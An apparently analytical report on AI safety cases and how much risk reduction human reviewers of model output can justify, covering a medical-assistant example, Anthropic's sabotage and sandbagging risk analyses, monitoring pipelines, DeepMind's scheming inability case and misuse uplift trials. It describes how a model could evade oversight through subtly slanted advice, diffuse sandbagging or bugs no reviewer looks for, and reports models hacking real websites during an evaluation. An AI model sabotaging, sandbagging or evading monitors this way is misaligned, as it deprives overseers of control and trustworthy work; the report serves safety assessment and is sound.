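# People between AI output and harm: how much credit a safety case may claim for human review

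## What a safety case claims when a person acts on model output

A safety case argues step by step, and with evidence, that the risks of using a system in a stated setting are acceptably low. Operators of nuclear plants, oil platforms and railways have written safety cases for decades, and AI developers have recently started to write them too. Many AI systems produce only text, and arguments for their safety often rest on the claim that the model cannot hurt anyone by itself, because a person has to act on the text first. This step may provide a great deal of protection or none, and readers cannot tell which until the developer explains who the person is and why that person would stop a harmful answer.

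### Claims, evidence and defeaters

Safety cases began in the British nuclear industry in 1965, eight years after the Windscale fire, according to *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (Habli, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025). Regulators moved from checking compliance with rules to setting a goal, and the operator had to show that the plant met it. Other British industries adopted safety cases after their own disasters, including the 1988 explosion on the Piper Alpha oil platform and the 2017 Grenfell Tower fire. The review of a Royal Air Force Nimrod lost in Afghanistan in 2006 drew attention to how a safety case can become mere paperwork. Habli and colleagues also concede that industries adopted the method because it seemed sensible, without conclusive evidence that it works.

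*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) breaks a safety case into objectives, arguments, evidence and a scope. The objective is the level of safety that the system must reach. The scope states the conditions under which the argument holds, including who can use the system. The paper requires a safety case to be about outcomes, so a case that relies on human review must show what the review achieves. Stating that a doctor reads every answer only describes a procedure. The paper also counts a system as unsafe until someone argues convincingly that it is safe. Credit is the reduction in risk that a safety case claims for a safeguard, and the doctor's checking earns none if nobody knows how well the doctor checks.

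Most safety cases are structured as a tree. A broad claim at the top rests on narrower claims, and the narrowest rest on evidence such as test results. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, show how easily such a tree can omit a claim it depends on. One claim in their invented example is that a developer could detect a new kind of cyberattack and take its model offline within seven days. Three narrower claims support it, one for each stage of the response. But the stages fit into seven days only if each begins as soon as the previous one ends, so they add this to the tree as a side-claim that a reviewer can see and question. For the last stage, they cite a successful test of the emergency shutdown, but they also include evidence that staff will not follow the procedure under pressure.

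A defeater is a reason to doubt a claim. Whoever writes the safety case must answer it or accept it as remaining risk. Barrett and colleagues distinguish three kinds, and all three can apply to the claim that doctors will catch a model's errors. Suppose a safety case supports this claim with a trial in which doctors caught 90 of 100 planted errors. A rebutting defeater is direct evidence for the opposite, such as hospital records full of errors that doctors let through. An undermining defeater is a reason to doubt the quality of the evidence. Perhaps the planted errors were crude. An undercutting defeater is a reason to doubt that the trial's result supports the claim, even if the trial itself was sound. For instance, the doctors in the trial knew that someone had planted errors, and doctors on a ward have no such warning.

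*Assurance 2.0* (2020), a manifesto for more rigorous safety cases, calls for a systematic, documented search for defeaters. One reason is confirmation bias, since people who write a safety case are arguing for their own system. Practice seems to lag behind. According to *Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026), defeaters are still ad hoc, inconsistently described and difficult to review.

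### Why limits on tools leave text as a route to harm

Developers usually contain an AI agent, meaning a model that operates software on a user's behalf, by restricting how it can directly influence the world. For example, they may keep it from posting to the internet or editing files. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes this as sandboxing. These limits are useful and engineers can test them, but they don't stop an agent from influencing the world indirectly, through a person who reads its output and acts on it.

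*Agent Safety Is Action Alignment* (Li and Zhao, 2026) separates harm that lies in a text, such as defamation or a leaked secret, from harm that lies in an action, such as deleting an account. An action *a* is over-privileged when the authority it exercises, auth(*a*), is not contained in the authority *A* that the user granted. A program outside the model can compare the two and block any over-privileged action. If a model has no tools, nothing it writes exercises any authority, so auth(*a*) is empty. The empty set is contained in every *A*, so the model's output always passes the check, whether it gives a correct dose or a fatal one.

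Li and Zhao leave harmful text to content moderation and refusal training because, they argue, such harm depends on the output alone, whoever asked for it. That is plausible for a leaked password but much less so for medical information. An anaesthetist needs to know what dose of a sedative is dangerous, but a poisoner could use the same information, so whether the text does harm depends on who reads it and can't be determined from the text alone.

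### One medical assistant, three users

Suppose a company offers an AI medical assistant that answers questions in text. It cannot order drugs, write to patient records or send messages. Three people use it. A doctor asks for a treatment plan and checks the answer before prescribing. A patient at home asks what to take and takes what the assistant recommends. A third person, posing as a nurse, asks about drugs and doses in order to poison a relative.

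"A human must act on the output" is true of all three. The doctor may be a filter, someone who catches a bad answer and does not act on it. The patient is more likely a conduit, someone who turns harmful output into harm without stopping or correcting it. The third person is the source of the threat, so counting that person as a safeguard would mean relying on the attacker to stop the attack. An accurate answer endangers the victim, so a poisoner who verifies the dose and corrects the model's mistakes makes the death more likely.

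Patients like the one in the example exist. Illingworth's *A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* retells the case of a 60-year-old who wanted to remove chloride from his diet, consulted ChatGPT and read that bromide can replace it. He ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months and arrived at an emergency department convinced that his neighbour was poisoning him. His bromide level was 1,700 milligrams per litre, against a normal maximum of 7.3. He had studied nutrition at college and meant the diet as an experiment on himself, so his decision was about as deliberate as one could ask for, but it did not prevent the harm. When Illingworth put the man's question to four chatbots in 2026, none repeated the mistake, but their answers left things out. A patient is probably worse at noticing a missing warning than a false statement, because an omission gives the patient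 no claim to question.

### The argument, premise by premise

Written out, the human step usually looks something like this:

1. The model produces only text.
2. Text does no harm until a person acts on it.
3. So a person stands between every output and every harm.
4. So the risk from the system is acceptably low.

Engineers can verify the first premise by checking what the model has access to. But the premise can easily become false even if the model doesn't change, for example if a hospital later connects the assistant to its prescribing software.

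The second premise, that output does no harm until a person acts on it, misses some cases. Defamation does damage when people read it, even if they do nothing further. People can also come to harm by failing to act. A Florida pastor is suing OpenAI, alleging that medical advice from ChatGPT kept him away from care, according to Reuters' *ChatGPT advice kept man from seeking medical treatment* (2026). CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* adds that the suit accuses the company of practising medicine without a licence. These are allegations, and this report cites no court finding that supports them. But the alleged route to harm is an ordinary one, and the premise doesn't cover it if somebody has to "act", so "until a person relies on it" would be better wording.

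On the third premise, the person involved is not always a reviewer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that human checking is often impractical, for instance in chat applications with millions of users, which leaves only the user to do it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) observes that much of the oversight of generative AI falls to users, whom the providers advise to check the responses. Such a notice makes the patient a reviewer in name only. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, insist that an organisation has to designate people for oversight and train them, and nobody has done either for the patient. Even with the doctor, coverage (the share of outputs that a person examines before anyone acts on them) may be incomplete, since a busy doctor may sign some plans unread.

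The largest gap is between the third line and the fourth. The presence of a person between output and harm supports no conclusion about risk without one of two side-claims. The causal-break claim is that harm done by a person who acted on the output is that person's doing and falls outside the system's risk. The filter claim is that a person will notice harmful or wrong output and not act on it.

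A safety case can easily slide between the filter claim and the causal-break claim, because the same sentence about a human having to act supports both. This is equivocation, where a key term changes its meaning partway through, and Barrett and colleagues list it among the fallacies that can invalidate a safety case. Either claim can fail without the other. If the doctor signs every prescription without reading it, the filter claim is false, but someone could still maintain that a doctor who signs a prescription answers for it. If the doctor catches nearly every error but a court holds the company liable for the few that get through, the causal-break claim has failed in law, even though the filter works as well as before.

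### What each claim needs as evidence

A causal-break claim is about where to draw the boundary of the system's risk, so experiments on how well doctors catch errors cannot support it. Support would have to come from the objective the safety case sets, from law (which has its own tests for when a later act ends the first party's liability), or from an agreement in which someone else takes responsibility for the hazard.

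Habli and colleagues come close to stating the claim when they discuss a capability threshold for models that could help a non-expert develop a biological weapon. They write that this type of harm requires a person with an adversarial mindset and the necessary resources, and that the model "does not, on its own, have the capability of producing harm". This is hard to dispute as a statement about models, and they use it to argue that a safety case must cover the wider system and the society around it, where such people live. The passage should therefore not be read as a reason to leave the harm out.

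*Safety Cases* (Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) rules out the causal-break claim by definition. In its framework, an AI system causes a catastrophe if the catastrophe happens and would have been unlikely without the AI's direct involvement, and human misuse explicitly counts. The poisoner's free choice therefore makes no difference. A developer could reasonably argue instead that the poisoner would have managed just as well with a textbook. That argument is about how much the model adds, so it needs evidence about what people can do with and without the model, and the fact that a human made the decision doesn't support it.

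Clymer and colleagues also count human reviewers as part of the system whose safety is at issue, along with the models and other software. So if a company counts the doctor's checking as a safeguard when it estimates the risk, it must also count the chance that the doctor misses a fatal dose. It cannot leave that death out of the estimate by calling it the doctor's own doing.

Buhl and colleagues' rule about outcomes supports the same conclusion. If a patient dies after following bad advice, the harm is the same whichever side of the boundary the death falls on. A causal-break claim can change who is responsible for a harm without changing the expected number of harms, so it earns no credit when the objective is to keep harm rare.

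A filter claim does concern how often harm happens, and its evidence must show how many outputs people examine and how many bad ones they let through (the miss rate). Writing about policing in *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing*, Relins and Birks (2026) doubt that such evidence will often be favourable. They call human review before action the most commonly proposed safeguard for high-stakes AI, but think it incoherent for many of the tasks that general-purpose models now perform. When an older, narrow system outputs a risk score, the reviewer adds context that the system lacks and does not have to redo its work. But to find an error in a long written analysis, the reviewer must already know the right analysis or derive it afresh, so the system saves no time.

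This objection probably goes too far as a general rule, because checking is sometimes much faster than writing. A doctor can look up a drug's maximum dose in a minute, while the treatment plan around it might have taken half an hour to write. The objection is stronger for omissions and errors of emphasis, where no single line is wrong and the doctor has nothing in particular to look up. How often the doctor misses wrong doses may therefore be a poor guide to how often they miss omitted warnings, and a safety case would need evidence on both.

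### Which role a person plays

Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, give four conditions a person must meet to reduce an AI system's risk by overseeing it. The person needs causal power, which is a real ability to change what happens, and epistemic access, which is enough knowledge to see the risk and know what would avert it. The person also needs the self-control to decide and follow through, and fitting intentions, which means wanting to reduce the risk. They argue that the first three conditions together make someone morally responsible, so they summarize effectiveness as moral responsibility plus fitting intentions.

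The formula explains why the causal-break claim and the filter claim come apart. A causal-break claim appeals to responsibility. A filter claim needs good intentions as well. The poisoner has the power, the knowledge and the self-control, and is fully responsible for the death, so the causal-break claim is at its most persuasive with exactly the user who filters nothing. The patient wants to get well but cannot recognise a bad answer. That makes the patient a poor filter, and the same ignorance makes it hard to hold the patient fully responsible. Only with the doctor might both claims hold. (Sterz and colleagues caution against carrying their notion of responsibility over into law.)

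For someone who is writing or judging a safety case, the conditions turn into questions to ask about a particular person and a particular harm:

- Does the person want to prevent this harm?
- Does the person know what could be wrong with the output?
- Does the person have the information, the time and the authority to refuse?
- Does the person judge separately from the model?

A person who wants the harm is a source of the threat, and the remaining answers only show how capable that person is of causing it. Someone who is indifferent to the harm, or who means well but fails on any of the other questions, is a conduit. If every answer is yes, the person is a possible filter, and their effectiveness has to be measured.

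Knowing what could be wrong takes more than general competence. Gaube and colleagues divide this knowledge into having the relevant cues available, noticing them and interpreting them correctly. An excellent clinician may not know that the assistant tends to leave out warnings about recently approved drugs.

Authority can exist only on paper. Sterz and colleagues describe pseudo-options, such as a stop button that does not work. In the medical example, a hospital might let doctors reject the assistant's plan but ask for a written justification each time and schedule ten minutes per patient. Missing authority also weakens the causal-break claim. In an experiment on overseeing drones, *Don't blame me* (2026) found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable, and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and a crash, than participants who had one. These feelings do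 not settle who was responsible, but it would be odd to assign all of a harm to someone who had no real way to prevent it.

The question about separate judgment should have its own line because a person can pass all the others and still fail this one. Sterz and colleagues give the example of a judge who sees a high predicted risk of reoffending and then notices mainly the facts that fit it. A doctor who reads the assistant's diagnosis before examining the patient is in the same position. The doctor knows as much as before, but their check of the diagnosis now depends on the diagnosis itself. One remedy Sterz and colleagues mention is to show people the output only after they have made up their own minds.

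### Credit belongs to a path

The answers depend on the harm as well as the person. Gaube and colleagues similarly treat the people in their framework as roles rather than individuals, so a radiologist who uses a diagnostic tool and overrides its mistakes is both a user and an overseer. Sterz and colleagues add that the two roles can conflict. A doctor with other patients waiting wants a plan quickly as a user, but ought to slow down as an overseer.

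The table applies the questions to six paths through the medical assistant, where a path is one hazard reaching one victim through one person's decision. The answers are illustrative, and a real safety case would need evidence for each.

| Path to harm | Wants to prevent it? | Knows what could be wrong? | Can refuse? | Judges separately? | Role |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor receives a dose ten times too high | Yes | Yes | Yes, given time | Yes, if the doctor looks up the dose | Possible filter |
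| Doctor receives a plan without a warning about an unfamiliar new drug | Yes | No | Lacks the information | No | Conduit |
| Doctor receives plans that slightly favour one maker's drug, over thousands of patients | Yes | Not from single answers | Sees too few cases | Hardly | Conduit |
| Patient receives a dose that is too high | Yes | No | Lacks the information | No | Conduit |
| Patient receives advice to take a drug that once caused an allergic reaction | Yes | Yes, if the patient remembers | Yes | Yes, from memory | Possible filter |
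| Poisoner receives an accurate answer about a lethal dose | No | Yes | Yes, but will not | Makes no difference | Source of the threat |

The doctor is a safeguard against the hazard in one row but passes on the hazards in the next two. The patient is very poor at judging doses but may be better placed than the doctor to catch the allergy. Even a very careful individual reviewer is unlikely to catch the biased plans, because each prescription is defensible and the pattern shows only in aggregate. For such hazards, Gaube and colleagues propose a separate layer of oversight, in which somebody monitors the system across many cases.

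So a sentence such as "human review reduces the system's risk by 80%" has no clear meaning, because it leaves out which risk is reduced and on whose path. Engineers in other fields already assess each hazard separately. Habli and colleagues describe a satellite that detects wildfires, with one set of requirements for fires it misses (it must identify 95% of active fires in the images it acquires) and another for false alarms (no more than the existing service's 52 a month). Good performance on one would not excuse bad performance on the other. A doctor reviewing an assistant's advice can likewise harm a patient in two ways, by accepting bad advice or by distrusting the assistant and rejecting sound advice.

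Which rows belong in the table depends on the scope of the safety case. If the company restricts the assistant to hospital staff and verifies who they are, the patient at home mostly drops out of the table and the poisoner becomes rarer, though a member of staff could still be one. If the company then opens the assistant to the public, the evidence about doctors remains true but covers a smaller share of the ways people can come to harm.

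## How published AI safety cases and risk reports rely on people

Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published an argument that their models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe, and both arguments depend partly on people. Anthropic considers officials who might act on a model's slanted advice and employees who might notice a model sabotaging their research. Google DeepMind's argument starts from how well companies already supervise their human staff. Other safety cases deal with misuse, in which the attacker is a person who may lack the skill to do much harm.

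### Officials who act on a model's advice

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, covers catastrophic risks from all of the company's models but concentrates on Claude Opus 4.6, the most capable at the time. One of these risks is sabotage, where a model uses its access inside an organisation to tamper with systems or decisions and so makes a later catastrophe more likely. Anthropic describes eight pathways, seven of which run through the technical work of AI developers, for example through code or training data. The eighth is "decision sabotage within major governments", which Anthropic (2025) had already listed in a pilot report. The model needs no tools for this, because it acts by influencing which information and ideas reach important decision-makers. Any harm then comes from what the officials do.

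Anthropic believes that governments account for a large majority of the remaining sabotage risk outside AI developers. It also thinks this pathway would take a model a lot of work, because the model would have to be selective about what it showed decision-makers and their advisers over many conversations, without being so obvious that somebody became concerned. Anthropic names three factors that reduce the risk and rates each one.

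| Mitigating factor | Rating | Anthropic's reasons |
|---|---|---|
| The model has no consistent tendency to sabotage decisions | Strong | The alignment assessment found no coherent dangerous goals, and a few very lightweight tests suggest that government use would not change this |
| Governments restrict what the model can do | Moderate | Governments adopt new technology cautiously, and AI models lack a reputation for high reliability |
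| Monitoring | Weak | Anthropic sees far less of outside use than of its own, though operators would have a fairly good chance of noticing clumsy or inexplicable recommendations |

Anthropic gives officials very little credit for judging the advice they receive. The factor rated strong is a claim about the model. The one rated moderate is about exposure, since advice that officials never ask for, or don't rely on, can't mislead them. Only the monitoring factor contains a filter claim, and Anthropic gives it the lowest rating. That low rating seems right, because the "fairly good chance" is a judgment that hasn't been tested in a trial of officials, and clumsy recommendations are the easiest to catch. A competent saboteur would slant its advice so slightly that the bias showed only across many cases, as in the treatment plans that slightly favour one maker's drug, and no single official would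 notice.

The moderate factor may also weaken as models improve. It depends partly on officials distrusting AI, and they will trust a model more if it gets more facts right. But accuracy on ordinary questions is poor evidence of what a model would do with real influence over policy, so officials could become less cautious without good evidence that sabotage is less likely.

Anthropic finds the remaining claim, about the model's tendencies, largely sufficient by itself because the pathway requires frequent misbehaviour across many contexts. It makes an exception for backdoors, hidden behaviours that an adversary has planted in the model. Anthropic has seen no successful attack of this kind, but it isn't confident that it would catch one, because its limited view of government use makes realistic testing difficult. It also ran a brief assessment of Claude Gov, a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5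 that refuses fewer requests in classified government work. Measures of deception and sabotage hardly changed, but the model cooperated significantly more often with tasks that would ordinarily count as misuse, in some cases beyond what Anthropic had intended.

### Two claims that the rest depends on

Anthropic ends its sabotage analysis with a list of the claims its argument depends on, each with an example of what would undermine it. Publishing possible defeaters in advance like this is good practice. Two of the claims are about people.

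One claim is that people who understand the situation take at least some part in every critical safety or security research function. The claim would fail if models did nearly all the important work in such a function and no human experts routinely reviewed it "in enough depth" to spot serious issues "sufficiently often". Depth and frequency are the right things to ask about, but Anthropic sets no number for either. It does set numbers elsewhere in the same list. It would reconsider its claim about monitoring if fewer than 25 technical staff had meaningful visibility into a model's behaviour in a relevant setting, and it counts a score above 60% on SHADE-Arena, a test of covert sabotage, as clear cause for concern. An outsider with the data could check whether either threshold had been crossed, but nobody could say exactly when expert review had become too shallow.

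The other claim is that no major government relies on a Claude model so heavily that the model could strongly influence high-stakes decisions. This claim would be undermined by credible evidence that any language model has such a role in a major government where Claude is deployed. Counting other companies' models is sensible, because a government that relies heavily on one model could easily come to rely on another. But Anthropic might not learn of such reliance. It has no sabotage monitoring for outside users and depends on voluntary reports, so a lack of reports is only weak evidence that officials don't rely heavily on a model. Customers could supply better evidence by telling Anthropic which decisions the model informs and who checks its advice.

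### Employees who might catch a saboteur

Anthropic gives more credit to people inside the company, at least on some pathways. One is targeted sabotage, where a model inserts a few very damaging bugs or tampers with selected experiments. Anthropic rates monitoring as a moderate safeguard against this and expects informal monitoring by users to be especially effective, because researchers usually work interactively with the model and can see what it does. It expects informal monitoring to be less effective when the model suggests hypotheses or interprets results, since that work consists of text and judgment.

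The company does not claim that its researchers catch most sabotage. It argues that catching even a low percentage of attempts is probably sufficient, because most of the damage is reversible and one discovery would set off a search for the rest. The arithmetic supports this up to a point. Suppose staff notice any given attempt with a probability of 5%, which would be a dreadful miss rate for a doctor checking prescriptions. If the model makes 50 attempts, the chance that they notice at least one is

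1 − 0.95⁵⁰ ≈ 92%.

If the model makes only one attempt, the chance that staff notice it is 5%. A safety case could therefore claim a lot of credit for the same reviewers against repeated, reversible sabotage, but almost none against a single irreversible act. The calculation also assumes independent attempts. If the model has found a type of bug that no reviewer looks for, staff are no more likely to notice the sabotage after 50 such bugs than after one.

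Diffuse sandbagging is harder for people to catch. A sandbagging model deliberately performs below its ability, for instance by writing slow code or pursuing unpromising ideas, and each instance looks like ordinary poor work. Anthropic notes that no critical part of its research workflow commonly runs on Claude without frequent human participation and review. It infers that selective sandbagging would probably not more than quadruple the time needed to implement a given experiment or safeguard. Anthropic counts this limited dependence on AI as only a weak factor, and expects the factor to weaken as automated research agents improve.

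The evidence for human review is thinner than the evidence for automated checks. At the time of the February report, Anthropic required manual review of code before anyone merged it into shared codebases. An AI reviewer could comment on a change but not block it. Employees also reported odd behaviour through internal channels. The company admits that it put only modest effort into evaluating how reliable these reports are, and that some important kinds of misbehaviour may never have been reported. It ran some tests of its automatic monitors, though not end to end. A moderate rating for the human and automated checks together is defensible, but this evidence would not have justified a numerical credit for the employees alone.

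### What changed by August 2026

In February, Anthropic wrote that catastrophic sabotage would be very unlikely if models could not reliably do complex technical work and people were heavily involved in reviewing everything the models did. At the other extreme, where models routinely carried out significant technical work with very little oversight, as senior employees do, it would be "highly plausible", depending on the models' goals and on monitoring. The company's later reports describe a move toward this second extreme.

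Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), from April, assesses Claude Mythos Preview, which staff used more autonomously than any earlier model. It leaves out the government pathway, along with every other pathway that runs through external use, on the grounds that only a small set of outside customers had the model. That is a reasonable way to narrow a safety case, but the argument gives no new reason to trust officials' judgment, and it holds only while access is restricted. In June, Anthropic (2026) released a closely related model, Claude Fable 5, for general use. The summary of its system card first described the alignment risk as "low", which Anthropic corrected to "very low" to match the body.

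The April update also narrowed its definition of the threat by excluding all "honest mistakes". In February, Anthropic had included innocent mistakes in especially high-stakes situations among the ways a model might cause harm. It makes sense to analyse deliberate sabotage separately, since evidence about a model's goals is much more relevant to sabotage than to error. But an official who acts on a sincere, wrong answer can do just as much damage. Anyone who cites these reports as evidence that AI advice to governments is low-risk should add a separate argument about mistakes.

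Anthropic's next full risk report, 186 pages long, appeared in August and covers Mythos 5 and a somewhat more capable internal system called Model 2. It again includes the government pathway, now called undermining decisions within major governments. Anthropic argues that the risk is lower in outside use because that use is smaller in volume and more conservative than its own, which resembles the February argument about cautious governments. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its overall estimate of misalignment risk in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. Those incidents were not about officials, so the new rating is not evidence that the government pathway itself has become more dangerous.

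The change in how people review the models' work inside the company is clearer. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) describes the process, drawing on the August document. AI monitors first screen a large part of internal use. A second automated stage then removes common false alarms and summarises what is left, and researchers read about 50 trajectories (records of a model's steps through a task) a week. The second stage cuts false alarms by a factor of about 185, but in two cases it also discarded most of the real problems. Researchers can't catch problems that never reach them, so a safety case would have to multiply their success rate by the share of real problems that gets through both automated stages.

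Mowshowitz also criticises Anthropic for excluding steps in which the model calls no tools from monitoring, on the theory that such steps can't be dangerous. This applies the text-only premise inside an AI company. But a model that tries to persuade its user does so in those steps. The exclusion may be a reasonable way to use limited monitoring capacity, but it leaves users as the main check on what the model tells them.

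The August report describes code review based on Claude Opus 4.8, and Mowshowitz infers that people no longer do most internal code reviews. This could be wrong, since people may still read some of the code. If it is right, February's mandatory manual review has shrunk a great deal within six months, and Anthropic would need new evidence that experts still examine critical work in enough depth. Mowshowitz also doubts that the company would notice trouble. In 141,006 runs of an evaluation, the models had unintended internet access, and they hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only through a large retrospective review prompted by events at OpenAI, although the records had been available for people to read all along.

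Outside reviewers have examined some of this work, but not the government pathway in any depth. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed a different section of the February report, on the risk that AI automates research and development. Its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* concludes that Anthropic's case does not adequately support its rating of "very low". METR (2026) published both an original and an updated review, because it expected Anthropic to revise the section, and advised readers to use the original. The finding can't be extended to the claims about officials or employees, but it shows that a reviewer with access to unpublished material can reject a developer's rating, which is a reason to want the same scrutiny for the other sections. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that oversees the company, has had the power to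 request external review of risk reports since April 2026. According to Mowshowitz, it had not used that power for the August report.

### Google DeepMind's premise about ordinary oversight

Google DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Phuong and colleagues published in 2025, is about scheming, where a model covertly pursues goals that its developers did not intend. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) is the work of six outside reviewers, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. The argument they examined runs as follows:

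1. To cause severe harm, a scheming model needs stealth at the level of the most skilled humans, and it also needs situational awareness (roughly, knowledge of what it is and where it is running).
2. Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of the two.
3. So it cannot cause severe harm by scheming.

Google DeepMind argues that a model needs both top human-level stealth and sufficient situational awareness to cause severe harm, and that the model lacks at least one of them. If both premises are true, it follows that the model cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind supports the second premise with tests of the model. It supports the stealth requirement in the first premise with a claim about human employees: "Humans subject to default oversight mechanisms cannot cause severe harm". According to Google DeepMind, oversight has in the past stopped all but the most skilled people from sabotaging or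 taking over the company, so a model under comparable oversight would need comparable skill.

Google DeepMind's premise is that oversight is sufficient against any model below the very top level of stealth, which gives ordinary supervision a great deal of credit. Anthropic, by contrast, calls its own monitoring weak or moderate, depending on the pathway. If Google DeepMind's premise is wrong, a model with only modest stealth might do severe harm, and the safety case would have to rest on the model's lack of situational awareness alone. The external reviewers doubt that argument too. In their view, the sources Google DeepMind cites show that situational awareness comes in degrees and matters for safety, but not that severe harm is impossible below some minimum level of it.

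Google DeepMind labels its evidence for the premise about humans "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers found no formal threat modelling, worked examples, case studies or data, only a short paragraph that they regard as an intuitive analogy. They offer two counterexamples. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows systems and caused estimated losses of $2 billion or more in the UK alone. On 1 August 2012 the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty code that sent more than four million orders into the market within 45 minutes, at a cost of over $460 million. Nobody at either company needed stealth to cause this harm, because they had access to a privileged system and the ordinary controls failed.

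CrowdStrike is a better example than Knight Capital. Google DeepMind's safety case doesn't define "severe harm", so the reviewers set their own threshold, which includes losses above $1 billion from a single incident. Knight Capital lost less than half that.

Both cases count against the premise even though they were accidents and Google DeepMind is concerned with sabotage. If a careless employee can get a disastrous change past the reviewers, a malicious one could submit the same change and call it a mistake. A defender of the premise could more persuasively reply that companies deploy vast numbers of changes and that disasters on this scale are rare. That is true, and it suggests replacing "cannot" in the premise with a rate, supported by evidence about how often harmful changes pass review, how bad the worst ones are and how quickly someone can reverse them. The revised premise would support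 a conclusion about low risk, but no longer one about inability.

The claim also carries over from humans to a model only if the oversight is comparable. The case is for "internal deployment", but the reviewers could not tell which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what controls. Nor could they tell whether the phrase covers only Google DeepMind or all of Google, with its roughly 185,000 employees and products such as Android and Search. A second researcher who reads every proposed experiment is a very different safeguard from an engineer who approves dozens of configuration changes a day. A model may also produce far more work than the employee it stands in for, so the same supervisors have less time for each piece.

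Human oversight can also deteriorate. In one type of pathway described in the external review, an organisation relies too much on AI and lets its safety work drift, and a later model exploits the weaknesses. On this view, the safety case treats human oversight as fixed when using the model may weaken it. Experiments are needed to establish whether people do become worse at checking AI output, but a safety case that depends on the answer should at least include the assumption as a side-claim. The reviewers also commend Google DeepMind for making an unusually explicit argument and publishing its tests. They could not establish whether the company used the case to decide on deployment or meant it only as exploratory research. The missing evidence matters much more if the company used the case to decide on deployment.

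### When the person is the attacker

In a misuse case, the human intermediary is someone like the poisoner. One threat in Anthropic's February report is that individuals or small groups with limited resources use a model to obtain chemical or biological weapons. None of the safeguards depends on the user changing their mind. For its more capable models, Anthropic uses classifiers that screen for dangerous exchanges in real time. It pays outsiders to find ways around them and protects the model's weights from theft. People do serve as a safeguard at one point, when staff manually vet the users who are exempt from the classifiers, but these staff judge the user and may never see the output.

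Two published examples show how to build a safety case around such an attacker. The 2024 cyber inability template by Goemans and colleagues helps a developer argue that a model is not capable enough to create unacceptable cyber risk. The developer describes how attackers might use the model, derives test tasks from those descriptions, sets the test conditions, and links the results to the main claim. The 2025 example safety case for safeguards against misuse, by Clymer and others, covers a model that may well be capable enough. A hypothetical developer hires testers to get past the safeguards, estimates how much effort that takes, and uses the estimate in a quantitative model of how many would-be attackers the extra effort would deter. The first argument can fail as soon as a more capable model arrives, and the second can fail when someone publishes an easy way around the safeguards.

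Both lines of argument lead to uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with the model than without it. Let *p*₀ be the probability that an attacker succeeds with the tools already available, such as a search engine, and *p*₁ the probability with the model as well. If *N* people make an attempt either way and each success does damage *D*, the expected harm that the model adds is

*N*(*p*₁ − *p*₀)*D*.

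Among 1,000 attackers, tripling the success rate from 1% to 3% adds 20 successes. Raising it from 40% to 42% adds the same number, though the proportional increase is only 5%. A safety case should therefore report both probabilities, since a ratio alone can make a small risk look alarming or a large one look trivial. If the model also leads more people to try, *N* rises too and the formula understates the harm.

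*N* already includes the attacker's decision to go ahead, so a safety case can't claim credit for that decision. The attacker's difficulty in carrying out the plan keeps *p*₁ below 1, which can limit harm. But a helpful model removes that limit, so a developer has to measure attackers' success with the model's help and can't assume that amateurs will remain incompetent. Anthropic judged in February that Opus 4.6 could not yet give uplift to well-resourced groups trying to make novel biological or chemical weapons, or give novices enough help to develop them. It rated this risk as low, with substantial uncertainty.

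Asking people how much a model helps them is a poor substitute for measuring it. When Anthropic surveyed 16 of its technical staff, their estimates of their own productivity gain from Opus 4.6 ranged from 30% to 700%. A randomised trial avoids relying on such estimates by comparing people who have the model with similar people who don't.

The research group Active Site ran such a trial in a biology laboratory between June and August 2025 and published it in 2026 as *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. The researchers randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and language models, on tasks that together represent part of the laboratory work of producing a virus. About four people with the models completed the whole set (5.2%), compared with about five without them (6.6%). The group with models did better on four of the five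 tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant. A later analysis that pooled the tasks estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

A developer could fairly cite the trial as evidence that most novices failed at this work even with help from a mid-2025 model. It is much weaker evidence that the models made no difference. So few people finished in either group that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate, and the pooled range includes an effect that large. The trial tested novices, so its results don't show how much an experienced biologist would gain. A safety case for a model released in late 2026 would need a new trial, or a good argument that the new model is no more useful in a laboratory than the ones these novices had.

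## When a human decision breaks the causal chain in law

A safety case that excludes a harm because a person chose to act on the output relies on a legal idea, even if it cites no law. Courts have long had to decide whether one person is still liable for a harm when someone else acts before it occurs. The later act, called an intervening act or *novus actus interveniens*, ends the first person's liability in some cases, depending largely on what the second person knew, intended and was free to choose. The doctrine is a poor fit for a doctor who honestly misses a model's error, because the doctor did not know about the error.

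### A free, deliberate and informed act

Courts in Britain and the United States usually settle causation in two steps. They first ask whether the harm would have happened but for the defendant's act. Many things pass this test. In the current version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, Michael Moore points out that Scottish timber and Henry VIII's obesity were probably both necessary for England's defeat of the Spanish Armada. So courts then ask which of these conditions someone should answer for, and they consider intervening acts at this second step. A company only needs to argue that a poisoner's choice broke the chain if the poisoning would not have happened without its AI assistant.

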